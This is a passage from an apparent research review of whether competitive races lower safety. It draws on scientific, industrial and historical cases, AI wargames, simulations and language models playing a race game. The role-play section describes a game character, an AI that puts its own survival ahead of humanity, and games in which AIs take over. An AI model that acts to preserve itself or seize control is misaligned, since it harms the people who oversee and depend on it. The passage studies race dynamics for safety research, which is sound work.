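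Hill and Stein could not assign rivals at random, so they used the fact that some proteins attract more competition than others. They predicted how often other papers would cite each structure, using features that scientists know in advance, such as the organism a protein comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with structures at the 10th. The more promising structures were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Teams finished them two and a half months sooner than the less promising ones, which typically took 1.8 years, but the more promising structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

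Promising proteins might have lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve. Controlling for a protein's size, which is a good guide to difficulty, reduced the estimated effect on quality by only 10%. Hill and Stein then looked at publicly funded groups whose mission is to cover as many proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and care less about being first. The quality of their structures also fell as a protein's promise rose, but less steeply. Subtracting their slope from the other scientists' slope removes the influence of any difficulty that both faced, and leaves an effect of 0.4 standard deviations in quality and about four months in speed.

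A direct comparison gives a weaker result. Teams that were actually in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but the quality of their structures was almost the same (0.018 standard deviations lower, with a standard error of 0.028). Hill and Stein argue that a race identified afterwards is a poor measure of how worried the scientists were at the time. When they used whether a protein was human as a proxy for competition, the estimated effect of a race that was certain to happen became about 12 times larger for speed and several hundred times larger for quality. Measurement error alone should have shrunk both original estimates in the same proportion, so something else is probably involved. Better laboratories may enter more races, which would hide a loss of quality, or the structures of human proteins may be of lower quality for other reasons.

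Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly assigned what each scientist read. Structural biologists who imagined that another team was very likely working on the same project expected to submit after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who imagined that they were alone, but planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks. About one in ten of the biologists who received the survey completed it. Scientists in other fields gave broadly similar answers. These scientists expected to hurry when racing, as did the students who turned over fewer tiles, but their answers suggest a smaller loss of care than the archive data do.

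### Customers who want a lenient test

New York drivers must have their cars' emissions tested, usually at a private garage. The state sets the price, so garages cannot win customers by charging less, but they can win them by passing cars that should fail. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found that owners were 11% less likely to return to a garage the year after it failed their car. A loyal customer's repairs are worth far more to a garage than the $11 or $27 test fee.

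A study of 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 measured competition by the number of other stations within 0.2 miles. After adjusting for each car's model, age, mileage and area, it found that one more nearby station raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. The increase is small because 93% of cars pass anyway, but it means that slightly more than one in every 100 cars that would otherwise fail passes instead. The first nearby rival had about three times the effect of the average one.

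| Tests compared | Change in pass rate for each extra nearby station, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All tests | 0.089 |
| Model years 1996–2000 | 0.254 |
| Model years 2001 and later | About 0 |
| Established stations | 0.073 |
| Stations in their first year | 0.293 |
| Stations that test only their own fleet | −0.82 |

The best evidence of cheating is that rivals affected the pass rate only for older cars, which are easier to pass falsely. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes before the test, but this also resets some of the car's internal monitors. The rules allow two unset monitors on older cars and only one on newer cars, so the trick works better on older ones.

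Fleet stations have no outside customers to lose, so nearby rivals should not affect them, yet their pass rates fell as the number of nearby rivals rose. Areas with more rivals may differ in some unmeasured way. If that difference also lowers pass rates at ordinary garages, the effect of competition is larger than estimated.

In Tsoy's model, competition encourages safety because accidents cost the firms money. New York's garages lost money by being careful, and carelessness harmed the people who breathed the exhaust. Carmakers may behave similarly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a later study that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions. The study measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose.

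### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She measured financial pressure by operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the following year was 7.4% lower. This estimate is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p ≈ 0.07), but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. The link was clearest among smaller airlines, and the largest ones showed no clear effect.

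Accident rates were also falling by about 7% a year for other reasons, such as better aircraft. An unusually profitable year therefore made about as much difference as one year of general progress.

Rose's study is about profit, so it bears on competition only if competition reduces profit. Competition became much fiercer after the United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, but Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. *Making Sense Airline Safety Debate*, a review from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, cites Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins, who found that the major domestic airlines' safety records improved significantly. These comparisons can't separate the effects of deregulation from those of better technology. The government also continued to regulate safety, so airlines competing on fares still had to carry out required maintenance.

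A later study by Madsen complicates the link with profit. It covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, found that they were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Rose's evidence suggests worrying most about the poorest airlines, but Madsen's points to those close to their target, where a small saving might decide whether they reach it. AI developers in a close race face the same temptation to save on safety.

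### The Manhattan Project after its rival dropped out

In July 1942, Robert Oppenheimer met a small group of physicists in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found faults in the assumptions behind this fear, and the work continued.

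The 1946 Los Alamos report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, gives a fuller calculation. Burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than the nitrogen reactions could replace it. Even under assumptions that exaggerated the danger, losses were at least 1.6 times gains, and only bombs far larger than those under consideration could heat the air enough to bring the ratio that low. The United States had already exploded several bombs by then, but the report still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

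Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's scientific leaders, wrote in his memoir that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending human life. His enmity, as *Racing to the precipice* defines it, was therefore below 1, since he preferred a rival's victory to disaster. A 1959 magazine article reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. Bethe insisted in 1976 that igniting the atmosphere had never been possible, so we don't know what level of risk would actually have stopped the project.

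The early check is a poor test of the race models because it took a few physicists' time and delayed nothing, so even a developer in a desperate race could have done it without falling behind. The project's response to the loss of its rival is more informative. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that they had never worked harder to speed up the project than between Germany's surrender and the use of the bomb.

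The public-information model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts the opposite, because a leader with such a long lead should choose total safety. The prediction still fails if we treat the Soviet Union as the new rival, since the Soviets were years behind and did not test a bomb until 1949. The project was hurrying for other reasons. The United States was still at war with Japan, and President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled that some colleagues hoped to save American lives, some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and others feared for their careers.

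These reasons can be added to a model as a cost of delay. Suppose that a lone developer needs 12 months of precautions for total safety, that half the precautions take half the time, and that each month of delay destroys 5% of the project's original value. At safety level S, its expected payoff is

S × (1 − 0.6 × S).

The payoff is highest when S is about 0.83, so the developer accepts a 17% chance of disaster even though it has no rivals. Han and colleagues' model comes closest to this, because it counts getting the prize sooner as a gain in itself. An AI developer that is losing money every month, or that expects its system to cure diseases, would also have a reason to hurry even without competitors.

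### Shared safety work and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines and aircraft makers compete for customers but share much of their safety work. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studies accident data and agrees on precautions for the whole industry. The risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% in the following decade, although newer aircraft and equipment probably account for part of the improvement.

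Competitors have good reasons to cooperate in this way. A crash makes passengers nervous about flying with any airline, and one airline loses little if another learns to avoid the same mistake. The design of a new aircraft is different, because it is a commercial secret and a manufacturer that finishes late loses sales.

In December 2010, Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft the following July, and Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August instead of designing an entirely new plane. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the MAX lists production pressure first among the problems it found. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, so it had an incentive to present the changes as minor.

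One of these changes was MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later got the regulator's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. After a MAX crashed in October 2018, the regulator estimated that the fault, if left uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The planes kept flying, and a second one crashed in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

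Boeing was behind its rival and took less care, as the trailing team does in some race models. But investigators started from two crashes, and a study of crashes alone will tend to find schedule pressure because most aircraft programmes have some. Airbus was in the same contest and had no comparable failure. Southwest's contract also fits Bennett and colleagues' account, in which a firm cuts care because its customers would rather not pay for it. Both explanations predict that Boeing would avoid requiring more pilot training, but only the race model requires that Boeing was in a hurry.

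### When competition lowers safety

Four conditions might explain why competition harmed quality in laboratories and garages but apparently did not make flying more dangerous.

| Condition | Protein structures | Emissions tests | Airlines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can buyers see quality? | Yes, after publication | They see the result and prefer leniency | Rarely before an accident | Everyday faults, but few catastrophic risks |
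| Who bears the harm? | Later researchers | People who breathe the air | Passengers, crew and the airline | Users and outsiders, possibly everyone |
| What is the penalty? | Little | Loss of the licence to test | Damages, lost customers and official penalties | Lost customers and lawsuits, with liability for a large disaster untested |
| Does the first take everything? | No, but coming second is costly | There is no race | There is no race | Unknown |

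**Whether buyers can see safety.** Making quality visible helps only if somebody rewards it. Anyone can look up a protein structure's quality scores, but competition seems to have lowered them because researchers were rewarded more for being first. In a review of airline safety research, Rose describes the worry that airlines would cut quality that passengers can't observe. AI customers notice when a chatbot invents a fact, but they can't see how carefully a developer tested the system before using it internally. Some customers may also prefer an earlier release or fewer restrictions, as Southwest preferred less training.

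**Who bears the harm.** An airline loses its own plane, crew and reputation in a crash, whereas one dirty car adds almost nothing to the pollution a garage owner breathes. AI developers resemble the airline when a product damages their reputation with customers. They would also suffer in a shared disaster, and a single developer could cause the whole of it. This gives developers more reason for care than garages have, but each would still consider only its own share of the loss.

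**Liability.** Penalties did not stop the garages. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Liability for an AI disaster has another weakness: a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer can expect to lose at most $10 billion, so it would refuse to pay $20 billion for a precaution that removed the risk entirely. For liability to end the race, as *The Suicide Region* proposes, this developer would need insurance or another source of money.

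Scientists hurried even though the first to finish did not take the whole prize. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that second-place projects were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations than first-place projects. New York's garages cut corners without being in a race. AI developers might therefore reduce safety work even if the first company to build AGI gained only a modest advantage.

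These industries differ in several of the conditions at once, so we cannot tell from the studies which one matters most. A better comparison would follow one industry through a change in a single condition, such as a new liability law that takes effect in some states but not others.

### Accidents that can't be repeated

Rose could only just detect the effect of profit, even with data on nearly 1,000 accidents. Aviation can also learn from its failures, because investigators can examine the wreckage and the manufacturer can change the design while other planes keep flying. Many ordinary AI failures are similar. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice harms a few people and can be corrected, and the break-in at Hugging Face gave developers an incident to investigate, much like a crash.

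The comparison with aviation fails for a disaster that harms everyone, because there may be no later model to correct. The protein studies have the same limitation, because the damage from competition in that field was mostly repairable. Later teams solved many of the rushed structures again and recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality. The best version of a structure appeared on average 4.1 years after the first, and Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

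The fear of igniting the atmosphere is a closer match, since the possible harm was global and nobody could run a trial. But the physicists were asking whether air loses heat faster than it can produce it, which known physics could largely answer. AI researchers have no comparable equation for predicting whether an advanced system will stay under control. Even in weapons physics, predictions could be badly wrong. In 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

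## Role-play exercises with experts and officials

Armed forces have used wargames since the late 18th century to practise decisions before they face them. Since 2017, researchers have adapted the method to AI. In a role-play exercise, people act as the leaders of companies and governments, and a facilitator decides the results of their actions. Players can negotiate, lie, form alliances and invent options that no payoff matrix lists. The exercises can also cover stages of AI development that no company has reached.

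### A game of Intelligence Rising

The best-documented exercise is Intelligence Rising. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version with eight players in four teams: the US president and defence secretary, their Chinese counterparts, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. Later versions kept the four teams, usually with two or three people in each. A game takes four to five hours, or about three in a shortened form, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

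Each turn covers about two years and has three steps.

1. The teams negotiate.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything it likes, and divides its research capacity among projects. It can't see the other teams' choices, and it can keep its own policy actions or research secret.
3. The facilitator works out the results and tells the players how the world has changed.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances must come before others. In the 2019 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent it had assigned to a project, and the dice decided whether the project succeeded. Safety research draws on the same capacity as research that makes AI more capable, so a firm faces roughly the choice that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model.

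The top technology in the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team is about to deploy it, the facilitator almost always offers the option to delay for safety. If the team goes ahead, a dice roll decides whether the system is safe. Several teams often reach this point on the final turn. Each rolls separately, and a single failure leads to a bad ending. If three teams each had an 80% chance of a safe system, the chance that all three were safe would be only 51% (0.8³). In *Racing to the precipice*, by contrast, only the winner's precautions matter.

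Facilitators have a lot of discretion. A US government team that tries to nationalise a company may have to pass an extra check representing opposition in Congress or the courts. After a treaty, the facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply or cheat. Facilitators also used different methods to decide how safe an advanced system was, which is the outcome that matters most for testing a race model.

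### What the facilitators saw

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw on 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours of play, from September 2020 to July 2024. Their evidence is mainly the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. For 17 of the games, the facilitator had recorded the main events on a form and ranked eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements, by how much they featured. Each facilitator reread their own forms and listed answers to three broad questions. The three then sorted the answers into clusters, in a session led by a fourth co-author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games.

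The paper reports no coding of transcripts, and it gives most frequencies in words.

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Firms raced when all research was public | "Almost always" |
| At least one team championed AI safety | "Almost every game" |
| The runner-up attacked to stop the leader | "Quite a few games" |
| States raced each other directly | "A large minority of games" |
| Someone broke an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly | "Common" in the few games with such an agreement |
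| A team delayed deploying the most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns | Never |

In the exercises, firms spent much of their time telling governments how important AI safety was. Those close to the most advanced AI then tended to ignore safety until the end, or tried to get governments to pay for it. A facilitator sees both what a firm tells others and where it puts its research capacity, including in secret, while researchers who study real companies usually see only the public statements.

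The absence of delays is the most striking result, because many players cared about safety. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance. But the players had to act as they thought a chief executive would, so their choices may show what people concerned about AI risk believe about companies rather than what companies would do. AI companies supplied the players for only four games.

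Two real developers have since delayed models over safety. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. These decisions are consistent with the games, because both systems were well short of the game's most advanced level, and players also sometimes paused at earlier stages. Games with such pauses often ended better. The games suggest that developers may become unwilling to wait at the last step, but nobody has yet observed a real company at that step.

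The main race models leave out the theft of AI models or research secrets, which was among the most common events in the games. A leader that expects theft cannot rely on its lead, so in the model of Armstrong and colleagues it would have less reason to be careful. It might instead slow down to improve its security, which was one of Anthropic's stated reasons for postponing training.

### Exercises with other starting points

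The AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, runs an exercise for 8 to 14 people. It begins in an imagined April 2027, when an American company has built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run the exercise more than 30 times, and most games ended with superintelligence. The race is already under way when the game begins, so the exercise can't show whether developers would start one.

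One player plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls rolling dice to determine his character's values. The result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests.

Someone who played two variants of this exercise reported opposite outcomes. In one, the American government was competent and deeply worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government had those qualities but too little leverage to get the Americans to agree, and the AIs won easily. With only one game of each, the players or the dice rolls could explain the difference, but the comparison suggests that a character description written before the game can affect the outcome as much as the race itself.

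The American research organisation RAND runs shorter exercises about government responses to AI crises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four games in which players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on another series describes seven two-hour games about foreign influence campaigns that exploit public anger about AI, with players who included former federal officials. None of these exercises has a player running an AI company, so they provide little evidence about how much a developer would invest in safety.

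Role-play exercises provide evidence about fear of a rival. In the game Cyber Surprise, American officials learn that China has an AI that is rapidly closing the security holes American spies rely on. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's account of six sessions, reports that many players wanted to sabotage the system before they lost their access. They had no reliable information about how capable the system was or how far comparable American models had progressed.

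In Abbink and colleagues' arms-race game, hiding the rival's weapons made attacks much rarer. Uncertainty did not calm the players in Cyber Surprise, perhaps because they feared a permanent loss of power. But no group knew what the Chinese system could do, so we cannot tell whether better information would have made the players more cautious or more aggressive.

### How much the rules decide

Intelligence Rising is a weak test of whether competition produces a race, because its designers built a race into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also made technology advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality. In the 2019 version, talent was scarce partly to create tension between the teams.

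Suppose the game has a 95% chance of producing a race if real developers are inclined to race, and a 90% chance if they are not. A researcher who started at even odds and then saw a race in the game would be only 51% confident that real developers are inclined to race.

The ending may also explain why no team delayed. A team that waits on the final turn cannot deploy a safer system later, so it gives up its chance of winning. A real company can still release its model after waiting three months. The 2026 race experiment reduced this problem by ending each race at random.

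Facilitators' rulings can have large effects too. In the Long Game Project's role-play software, a player's action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die, plus a modifier, reaches a difficulty set by an adjudicator. With no modifier, a difficulty of 11 gives a 50% chance of success and a difficulty of 14 gives 35%. If a treaty needs three such actions to succeed, an adjudicator who is slightly more pessimistic about diplomacy, and sets each difficulty at 14 instead of 11, would reduce the treaty's chance from 12.5% to about 4%.

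*Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes a way to study this influence. Players follow a fixed script, so they don't react to rulings, and researchers can compare methods of adjudication on the same moves. The designers of Intelligence Rising could give the recorded moves from one game to several facilitators and compare their rulings.

The facilitators probably held similar assumptions to the people who build race models. They developed the first structured version at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had published *Racing to the precipice*. They recruited most players by word of mouth from people already interested in AI strategy and risk. When the games and the models produce similar results, a shared view of the problem may be part of the reason.

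Players also lose nothing if the world ends in the game, and a reckless finish may be more fun than a cautious one. In the early unstructured games, the designers suggested that one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely. Over 40 actions, this would produce about four unlikely moves, enough to make the whole story improbable even if every other step was realistic. Paying players by results would make them take the outcome more seriously, but the designers would then have to decide what each outcome was worth, and players would no longer rely on their own judgement of what a company wants.

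Some evidence suggests that role-play can predict behaviour. Avin and colleagues cite research in which both experts and novices were very poor at forecasting decisions in conflicts when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the conflict did much better. This is a good reason to prefer role-play to simply imagining what rivals would do. But those players didn't also have to imagine a new technology or several years of political change.

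### What the designers want from the games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe *Intelligence Rising* as "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes", though they also use it to explore possible futures. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Avin works, calls it a training workshop for present and future decision-makers. A game needs to contain a race to teach people about the dangers of one, so building a race into the rules is not a flaw when the purpose is teaching.

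The designers also acknowledge most of the weaknesses. They note that the facilitators' observations are not independent, because the facilitators discussed their games with one another. They call for other teams to build their own exercises. After every game, they tell players that the timeline is faster than many experts expect, although they now think its pace matched real progress surprisingly well up to 2024.

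However, their paper also recommends policies, including more coordination between rivals and early preparation for nationalisation. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he hoped the game would help the Trump administration see the need for cooperation. An official who changes policy after playing should know which events came from the players and which from the rules. The games are more useful for finding possibilities that a model has missed, such as theft, than for estimating how likely those possibilities are.

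### Randomising one feature

Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention policy games that compare decisions under different conditions. An experimental wargame does this by randomly assigning many groups to two versions that differ in one feature. Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues came close to this design in a crisis game with 580 players, varying whether a team could hack its rival's nuclear command system and whether its own was vulnerable. Fear of vulnerability created no immediate pressure to use nuclear weapons first, but confidence in a hack encouraged more aggressive attacks.

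A version for AI developers could start every group from the same position, in which two companies are one step from the most advanced AI, one is slightly ahead, and neither has finished its safety research. Because the researchers would set the lead, it couldn't reflect the players' own habits, which it did in the 2026 race experiment. Groups would also only need to play the last few turns. Researchers could then vary one of these features.

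| Feature | Two versions | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Rival's progress visible or hidden | Whether openness makes a close race more dangerous |
| Prize | Extra reward for finishing first, or the same reward for any safe system | Whether competition causes the cuts in safety |
| Assurance | Rival's pause verified or merely promised | Whether players are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma |
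| Ending | Known final turn or random ending | Whether the final turn explains the lack of delays |

The main measures would be the share of research capacity that the leader gives to safety and whether the leader delays deployment. Facilitators would follow written rules for common actions, and each would run both versions equally often. People who didn't know which version a group had played would record the results.

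Running enough games is the main obstacle, because each game counts as only one observation. Suppose 20% of leaders delay after an unverified promise and 50% delay after a verified pause. Researchers would need about 39 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With eight players per game, those 78 games would require 624 people. Intelligence Rising's three facilitators took almost four years to run 43 games.

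Shorter games would help, but Gruetzemacher told Axios that his team had tried for a long time to shorten Intelligence Rising and that "it just doesn't work". An experiment on one decision needs much less of the scenario, however, and RAND fits a whole crisis into two hours. Since professionals often play standard laboratory games much as students do, researchers could run most groups with ordinary participants and reserve AI company staff for a smaller comparison.

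## Computer simulation and language-model players

Researchers use computers to study AI races in two ways. They can program simple players to follow a race model's rules, which shows what the model implies when its assumptions change. They can also prompt a language model to act as a developer and record its choices. These choices are not fixed by the race model's rules, so they can surprise the researcher, but they may differ from what a person or a company would choose.

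### Hubs and neighbours

In *To regulate or not*, the original evolutionary model, any player can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the players in a network, where each one races against and copies only its neighbours. Every player is either always Safe or always Unsafe, and decides whether to copy a neighbour by comparing their total payoffs from all their races.

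On a square grid of 1,024 players with four neighbours each, Unsafe play still took over in nearly all of the dilemma zone, the range of risk in which players would do better if everyone were Safe. Safe play did much better in scale-free networks, where most players have a few links and a few hubs have many, but even there Unsafe play won when the risk was near the bottom of the zone.

The payoffs in a short race with a 50% risk help explain why hubs matter. With the settings used by Cimpeanu and colleagues, two Safe players get 51 points each, and two Unsafe players get an expected 38 each. An Unsafe player who meets a Safe one gets an expected 76. An Unsafe hub with 40 Safe neighbours collects about 3,020 points, far more than a player with four links could. Its neighbours copy it, and once they are all Unsafe, the hub gets only 1,530 points, compared with 2,040 for a Safe hub with 40 Safe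 neighbours. If the two hubs are linked and compare payoffs, the Unsafe one will become Safe.

The benefit of hubs depends on adding up each player's payoffs across its links. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's total by its number of links, the benefit almost disappeared. A company that sells in many markets does earn more in total, but a rival deciding whether to cut its testing would probably consider how much the cut earned per product. Frontier developers are also few, and most compete with all the others, so a network of 1,000 players with a handful of hubs describes them poorly.

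Cimpeanu and colleagues also made the best-connected players, the hubs, permanently Safe one after another. In a short race in the dilemma zone, this sharply reduced unsafe play among the rest. In a long race, making only the largest hub permanently Safe was usually enough to make everyone Safe, even where unsafe play is the better outcome in the model. Without a network, making 10% of the players permanently Safe had very little effect. Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which a leading company's good practices spread to its rivals, would therefore work much better in a race with hubs than in one where every player meets every other.

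### Promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) added promises and penalties to the original model. The researchers first let players punish anyone who was Unsafe. When punishment was effective and took little from the punisher, players became Safe even at low risk, where the model's measure of welfare favours speed. The researchers call this over-regulation.

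In the alternative model, two developers can promise each other to play Safe. The promise holds only if both make it, and only a developer who breaks it is punished. A developer willing to make the promise plays Unsafe against anyone who refuses.

To see how this works, take a prize worth 1 per round and Unsafe play that is 1.5 times as fast, and ignore other income and the cost of promising. Two developers who keep their promise get 0.5 each. If either refuses, both play Unsafe and each gets

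0.75 × (1 − risk).

The payoff from refusing is 0.30 at a 60% risk, which is lower than the payoff from promising, and 0.60 at a 20% risk, which is higher. Promising becomes the better choice for each developer once the risk passes 33%, the same point at which safety becomes better for the players as a group. In the model, a regulator therefore doesn't need to know the risk, because developers who follow their own payoffs will also choose what is better for the group.

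Cheats, who promise to be Safe and then play Unsafe, are the main threat to this arrangement. At a 60% risk, a cheat could expect 0.60 instead of 0.50. In the simulations, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, but it also slows the punisher. If the punisher's speed drops only from 1 to 0.7, it stays ahead of the cheat, but if its speed drops to zero, some cheats survive.

Promises still helped when the researchers made copying ten times more or less sensitive to earnings, and when an outside institution did the punishing. But in every version, the risk of being Unsafe fell only on the developer who took it. If Unsafe developers also endangered rivals or the public, failing to punish those who never promised could be a serious mistake.

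The table shows how each change affects the original model's central claim about short races, that unsafe play takes over in the dilemma zone.

| Change to the model | Does unsafe play still take over? |
|---|---|
| Players on a grid | Yes, almost everywhere |
| A network with hubs | Much less often |
| The same network, with payoffs divided by links | Yes, with slight differences |
| Permanently Safe hubs | Less often still |
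| Mutual promises with cheap punishment | Rarely |

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators to a model of developers, regulators and users. If commentators always report accurately on developers, users can follow their advice, and developers build safe products even without strict regulation. Accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development increases when commentators gain little from being right and lose little from being wrong.

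All these simulations test whether a conclusion still holds when the assumptions change, but they provide no new facts about developers. Cimpeanu and colleagues averaged 250 runs for each setting of their scale-free networks, which gives a more reliable estimate of what the model implies but doesn't show how any company behaves. The simulations do suggest what to look for in companies, such as whether developers copy the richest rival or the most profitable practice, and whether a developer can enforce a rival's promise.

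### Language models play the race game

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reran the 2026 race experiment with language models instead of people. Each of the seven models played 30 two-player races, always against a copy of itself. The first column of figures below covers the first five rounds at all three levels of risk. The other columns cover whole races, and a dash means the paper gives no such breakdown.

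| Player | Unsafe play, first five rounds | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| People | 56% | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
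| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |

The three Gemini models took less risk as the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%, whereas people's behavior barely changed. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level. At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe yields a higher payoff whatever the rival does, yet the model chose Safe almost 88% of the time. It may have been responding to the word "unsafe" rather than to the payoffs.

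Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in nearly every decision at 10% risk and almost never at 90% risk. If the three treatments were equally large, its overall Unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it also mostly played Safe at 60%. This strategy works well for two identical players, because two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones at 10% risk and much worse at 60% and 90%. But the model only played against itself, so the races don't show how it would play against a reckless rival.

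Pham and colleagues also sorted 760 records of play, 340 of them from people, by the players' moves and positions in the first five rounds. They found eleven common patterns, and people showed all of them. Claude Opus 5 showed only two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three. Part of this difference arises because each model had fewer records than people did. A model that followed a pattern 2% of the time would have a 30% chance of never showing it in 60 records, while a pattern that common among people would almost certainly appear in 340. But sample size can't explain why most of the models' records were so heavily concentrated in a few patterns.

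A language model can match the human average without playing as people do. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of Unsafe play was within two percentage points of the human rate, but 52% of its records fitted none of the eleven patterns. When the researchers tried to predict each choice, the rival's last move accounted for 7% of the predictive weight for this model and 48% for people.

Pham and colleagues told some models how much risk their company's executive liked to take, using six descriptions from very cautious to very bold. This short description affected play more than anything in the rules. Moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher could therefore make the race careful or reckless by rewriting a sentence of the prompt. In people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to play.

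### Races with three to five players

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in larger groups.

| Players in the race | Unsafe play by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe play by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the number of rivals increased, but this is weak evidence against the prediction that more rivals mean more danger. Each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races. The payoffs also changed with group size, because the same four points of income per round were split among more players. Two Safe players each earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 point per round, while five Safe players each lose 0.2 (4/5 − 1). A cleaner test would raise the total income in proportion to the number of players, to keep each player's share the same.

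In these larger races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When its executive liked risk, it played Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). As in the human experiment, players who often choose Unsafe tend to end up ahead, so neither comparison isolates the effect of position. GPT-5.4-nano showed no clear difference between leading and trailing players.

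### Checking that a model understands the game

People had to pass a test of the rules before they could race. Pham and colleagues gave a more detailed test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and collected 685 answers.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the points for one round | 100.0% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Working out the final score | 53.3% |
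| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

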